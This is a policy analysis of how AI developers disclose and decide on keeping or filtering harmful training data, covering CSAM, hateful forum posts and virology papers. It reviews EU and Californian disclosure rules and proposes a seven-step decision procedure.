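Large AI developers say they filter harmful material out of their training data, but they publish little about what lawful harmful material they keep, or why. The disclosure rules they face mainly cover copyright, personal data and illegal content. A developer that wants to keep harmful material for safety therefore has to write most of its own policy. On the evidence so far, that policy should require the developer to check whether it may hold the material before considering whether the material is useful.

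### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, in which OpenAI writes that its pipeline filtered the data, "including to reduce personal information", and names no other category. OpenAI also credits the model's improved alignment partly to the composition of its pretraining data, but does not explain what it changed. Outsiders cannot tell whether it removed harmful material or added it. OpenAI was more specific in 2025, when it disclosed that it had filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss.

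OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate document required by EU law, gives slightly more detail. The company trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, and it names Common Crawl as a source. It writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI compared any of this model's training images with a hash list.

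Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is vague in the same way. Google writes that its filtering "may involve" removing content that is pornographic or violent, or that breaks laws on CSAM. The document covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, only some of which generate images, so the same training image carries different risks depending on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's cleaning methods but does not explain what the classifiers detect.

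Reflection, which publishes the weights of its Beam model, acknowledges in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that it has not yet built filters for individual harms.

### The child-safety commitments

Developers have made their most specific promises about child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology, organised a set of child-safety commitments for AI companies. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI promised to detect and remove CSAM from their training data and to report confirmed cases.

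The companies also promised to address the risk of having pictures of children alongside adult sexual content in the training data of image, video and audio generators. Both kinds of material can be lawful, so the companies have accepted that lawful material can be dangerous in combination. Any of them that kept pornography in an image generator's training data as a safety measure would have to explain how this fits the promise.

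*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects what the companies reported about their first year. Google found CSAM in datasets it was preparing in 2025 and reported it to NCMEC before training. Anthropic was still setting up hash matching and had begun filtering explicit images from its web crawls. Mistral uses classifiers to remove all nudity, so that its staff see less of the material, and avoids websites known for illegal content.

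Meta filters its data for abuse images but exempts some sources, including datasets that people have fully reviewed and platforms that appear to do their own screening. Meta relies partly on a platform's public statements to judge whether it screens. The exemption looks hard to justify, because a hash check takes few resources and a platform's screening can fail.

Thorn did not audit any of these statements. Keeping children and adult sexual content apart is also difficult. Metaphysic, a company that makes AI video for film studios, told Thorn that its tools recognise sexual content with about 95 percent accuracy but are worse at estimating age.

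Figures on reports to NCMEC can give a false impression of how well a company checks its training data. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company reported 5,005 items in the second half of 2025, but the hash matching it describes there applies to files that users upload. The table summarises what the five developers have stated.

| Developer | Abuse images in training data | Other harmful material |
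|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Measures "may include" hash matching and classifiers | Filters for "safety", with no categories given for GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Uses hash matching and classifiers; found and reported some CSAM in 2025 | Filtering "may involve" pornographic and violent content |
| Anthropic | Was setting up hash matching in early 2025 | Uses classifiers for unstated purposes; had begun filtering explicit images |
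| Meta | Filters most sources, with exemptions | Its answers to Thorn on training data concern abuse imagery only |
| Reflection | Removes sexual content in general | Plans filters for individual harms |

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including those who publish their weights, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary, which must cover all stages of training. A provider must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of its public data of that type, such as text or images. It must also list the top 10 percent of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million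 or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In one part of the form, the provider need only describe in general terms how it avoided or removed illegal content, "in particular" CSAM and terrorist content. The Commission excludes ordinary data selection from this part, so a developer that deliberately kept a lawful archive of hateful posts would not have to explain the decision there.

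The archive might still appear elsewhere on the form. Li and colleagues got their best steering results when 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan. A developer that took that much from a published dataset would pass the 3 percent threshold and have to name the dataset, but would not have to explain why it was included.

In practice, developers disclose less than the form calls for. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searched for the summaries when enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, and that xAI had not mentioned removing CSAM from the data for its Grok model.

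AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tracker, has since counted 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack one. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark each get a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro gets a C+ and a C. The highest grades go mostly to smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The grades show that a developer can give much fuller answers, but they cover the whole form and do not measure how well anyone filters harmful content.

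Regulators can request more information than the public sees. The AI Act requires most providers to keep technical documentation on how they obtained, selected and filtered their data. It exempts some open models, but not those with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models. The EU's code of practice, which WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* describes as voluntary, includes a form for this documentation. Developers use the form to describe what they did to detect unsuitable sources, including CSAM and intimate images shared without consent.

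The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. It lists filtering training data as one possible measure against risks such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and it calls for developers to justify their measures in a report to the AI Office. A developer could use that report to argue that keeping certain material in the training data made its model safer, though the code does not specifically call for this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta announced in 2025 that it would not.

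California's law on training data, AB 2013, has a similar gap. *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises it for requiring developers to disclose when they began using a dataset, but not whether it contains CSAM or information about biological weapons, or how they filtered it.

### A procedure for deciding

None of these rules tells a developer how to decide what to keep. The following procedure is a proposal based on the law, experiments and incidents, and no regulator requires it as a whole. A developer would put seven questions to each collection of harmful material, in this order:

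1. Is it lawful to hold the material everywhere the developer will store it or give staff access? New Zealand, for example, bans possession of the Christchurch gunman's manifesto.
2. Is there evidence that training on it makes this kind of model safer? Friedrich and colleagues' image generator became less safe when they added unsafe images.
3. Would a substitute work as well? European privacy law already demands this test for personal data when a developer relies on legitimate interest.
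4. Can the developer contain both the material and the trained model? People downloaded GPT-4chan more than a thousand times before Hugging Face blocked it.
5. Who approves the use? OpenAI blamed a miscommunication after a contractor collected images that the company said it had never wanted.
6. What will the developer record? NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports because they did not show where the files came from.
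7. How will the developer remove the material later? LAION could not recall the copies of its dataset or the models that others had trained on it.

A developer should determine whether it can legally hold material before testing the material's benefit, because the test requires holding it. It cannot determine this for a web crawl it has never examined, so it should compare links and files with the child protection groups' lists as it collects them, even though American law does not require it to search.

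Without evidence of a safety benefit, a developer cannot justify keeping the material on safety grounds. The developer may have another reason, such as the material's value to medicine, but it should record that reason honestly and still answer the remaining questions.

Reasonable developers could disagree about how much evidence is enough. One might accept a result from a small model, because a full-scale comparison would mean paying for two large training runs. Another might insist on tests at several sizes, because effects can change with scale. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, for example, starting commentary early helped the larger model much more than the smaller one.

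Developers' policies could also differ on who must approve the use of harmful content. A large company can require agreement from a safety team and a lawyer who do not answer to the people building the model. A laboratory of ten people has no such separation, so it might ask a university ethics board or an outside specialist. In either case, approval should cover a specific collection and use, so that a team with permission to train a detector cannot later use the same files to train a chatbot.

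### An archive of hateful posts

Suppose a company wants to use three years of posts from an abusive forum to make its chatbot less hateful. It can usually hold the posts lawfully for internal training. It should first search them for documents that some countries ban. If European privacy law applies, it should also establish a legal basis for using the posts and remove names and other personal details.

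Li and colleagues' results justify an experiment but not yet a full training run. The company could train three small models, adding the forum posts to the first, the same amount of text from a polite forum to the second, and more ordinary web text to the third. Comparing the first two would show whether the benefit came from the abuse or from the conversational style, which Li and colleagues did not test. The company would then give all three models its usual safety training and compare them. It should also fine-tune them further, because Yang and colleagues found that early exposure to harmful examples can make safety training wear off faster.

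The company could test substitutes by training two more models, one on rewritten posts and one on the original posts with critical comments added. If the rewritten posts work as well as the originals, the company should use them and delete the originals. If the posts with comments work best, the company has a good argument for keeping the abusive text.

A company can manage containment if it runs the finished chatbot on its own servers, where it can screen answers and withdraw the model. Its records should include the source and amount of the text, who approved it, and the results of every comparison, including any that counted against the plan.

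Planning for removal affects when the posts should enter training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. If the posts are added late, the company can return to a checkpoint saved before them and repeat only the last part of the run. But Minder and colleagues found that comments throughout pretraining worked better than comments added only at the end, so making the posts easy to remove may sacrifice some of the benefit.

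If the experiment succeeds, it will probably lead to a hosted chatbot trained on annotated posts with the names removed. A developer could still reasonably decline to train one, because people would have to read a sample of the abuse to check the annotations, and other methods might give most of the same protection.

### A set of virology papers

Suppose a company has 40,000 virology papers from open journals and wants to use them to train its model to recognise dangerous requests. Holding published papers is usually lawful. The company should check separately for anything resembling an attack manual, which British terrorism law could cover, and for unpublished technical data, which it may need an export licence to show to foreign engineers.

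The evidence does not support the safety argument for training on weapons-related material. *Deep Ignorance* found that removing such material from the training data gave lasting protection, and Rathi and Radford's model learned to refuse medical questions even though medical content had been filtered from its training data. The company could reconsider if Glarou and Jaggi's method is shown to work on real weapons-related material.

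The company may still want the papers because they would help vaccine researchers. It could put the riskiest ones in a database for approved users, or train a removable module on them. An outside biosecurity specialist should help choose those papers, because the company's own engineers may not recognise which findings are dangerous. Pannu estimates that about 1 percent of biological data needs restriction. That estimate is for datasets, not papers, but a similar share here would be about 400 of the 40,000 papers, and the rest could stay in the training data.

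Anthropic relies mainly on controlling access. It states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. The general public gets Fable, with safeguards that block high-risk biology, while vetted life scientists can use Mythos with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so the public's protection depends on the safeguards working and on nobody stealing the weights.

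This choice is defensible for a company that keeps its weights private. The company can improve its safeguards after release, and legitimate researchers get a more capable model. A more cautious developer would also filter the most dangerous papers, so that some protection would remain if the safeguards failed. The better choice depends on how much useful biology the filter would remove, which published experiments have not measured in a model as capable as Mythos.

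### An image crawl with matches to known CSAM

In the third case, a company in the United States has crawled two billion images, and a scan finds 60 strong matches to known abuse images. The procedure stops at the first question. Nobody in the company can approve training on those files, and a British authorisation to test models would not change that.

The company should first stop copying the dataset and lock the matched files, including those in backups, so that ordinary staff cannot open them. If the company counts as a provider under American law, it must then report the images to the CyberTipline and preserve them for a year, away from anyone who works on training. Each report should include the image's web address and whether a person has confirmed the match.

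A company that is not a provider is in a harder position because it has too many images to use the American defence and gets no automatic immunity for reporting them. It should contact a lawyer and the authorities immediately rather than decide on its own whether to delete the evidence.

Cleaning the dataset means removing more than 60 files. Hash lists miss abuse images that nobody has identified yet, and LAION's experience suggests most of those will be among the explicit pictures. The company should also remove weak matches, similar images and, in most cases, all explicit material. It can delete weak matches without checking them, but a trained reviewer should confirm them before the company reports them. Amazon said its scanner, set to flag even weak matches, produced many false positives.

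The hardest decision is what to do with any model that has already trained on the crawl. The company cannot prompt an image generator to find out whether it memorised the pictures, because a successful test would produce an illegal image. For a generator, the safest course is to withdraw the model and retrain it on clean data. For a model that accepts pictures but writes only text, cleaning the data for the next version might be enough, since the model cannot show anyone a victim's photograph, though developers could reasonably disagree.

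### When the developer publishes the weights

A policy needs different rules for containment and removal if the developer publishes the model's weights, because the developer can then no longer screen the output or recall the model. Any safety benefit also has to be in the weights, so results that depend on steering the model during generation do not count. Before release, the developer should fine-tune the model as an attacker would and check whether the benefit survives.

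*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes careful selection and filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a published model. The paper, which sets out research priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for shared filters for weapons-related content and for CSAM. These would particularly help smaller developers, which may have neither biosecurity experts nor access to confirmed abuse images.

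Beam is a model with about 500 billion parameters that anyone can download, and its protection against specific harms comes mainly from post-training. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 83.3 percent of harmful requests about biological weapons, and some of its other answers were too general to help anyone. But these results are for the model as released, and a user who downloads the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

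Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially add to the threat from comparable open models. This comparison matters because withholding one model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. However, if every developer compares its model only with the others, the accepted risk can rise a little with each release. A policy for open weights should therefore also set a fixed limit, such as a cap on how much help a model may give a novice after fine-tuning.

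For the hateful archive, this means publishing a model only if, before any correction, it is no more abusive than one trained on clean data. Li and colleagues' raw 4chan model did not meet that standard. For the virology papers, it means removing the dangerous ones before training.

### Disclosure without directions

A developer that keeps harmful material should tell the public, but a detailed account could help others find it. How much it can safely disclose depends on the material. Naming a famous forum reveals nothing new. A list of the 400 most dangerous virology papers would save an attacker the work of compiling it, which is why *Deep Ignorance* published its models but not the documents it had removed. A list of links to abuse images must go only to the authorities and child protection groups. Publishing a cleaned dataset can also reveal those links to anyone who compares it with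 the original, unless many harmless entries are removed too, as LAION did.

Current disclosures are vaguer than this problem requires. OpenAI or Google could state that it had compared every training image with NCMEC's hash list, and report the number of confirmed matches, without telling offenders anything about where to look. Disclosing how much hateful text a developer kept, why it kept it and the results of its experiments would not tell them either. Exact keywords and detection thresholds are more sensitive, because people could use them to get material past the filter.

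The developer could therefore publish the type, amount and purpose of the material, together with its test results, and show the full list of sources only to regulators and vetted auditors. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the list on the day training began, so that an auditor could later check that the developer had not altered the list. Nobody could use the hash to recover the list.

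People the material concerns need a different kind of access. The European Commission recommends that providers voluntarily tell copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether a model was trained on content from a particular website. A developer could extend this to people who are attacked by name in an archive of hateful posts. They could find out whether the developer holds posts about them and ask for those posts to be removed, without the developer publishing an index of the abuse.
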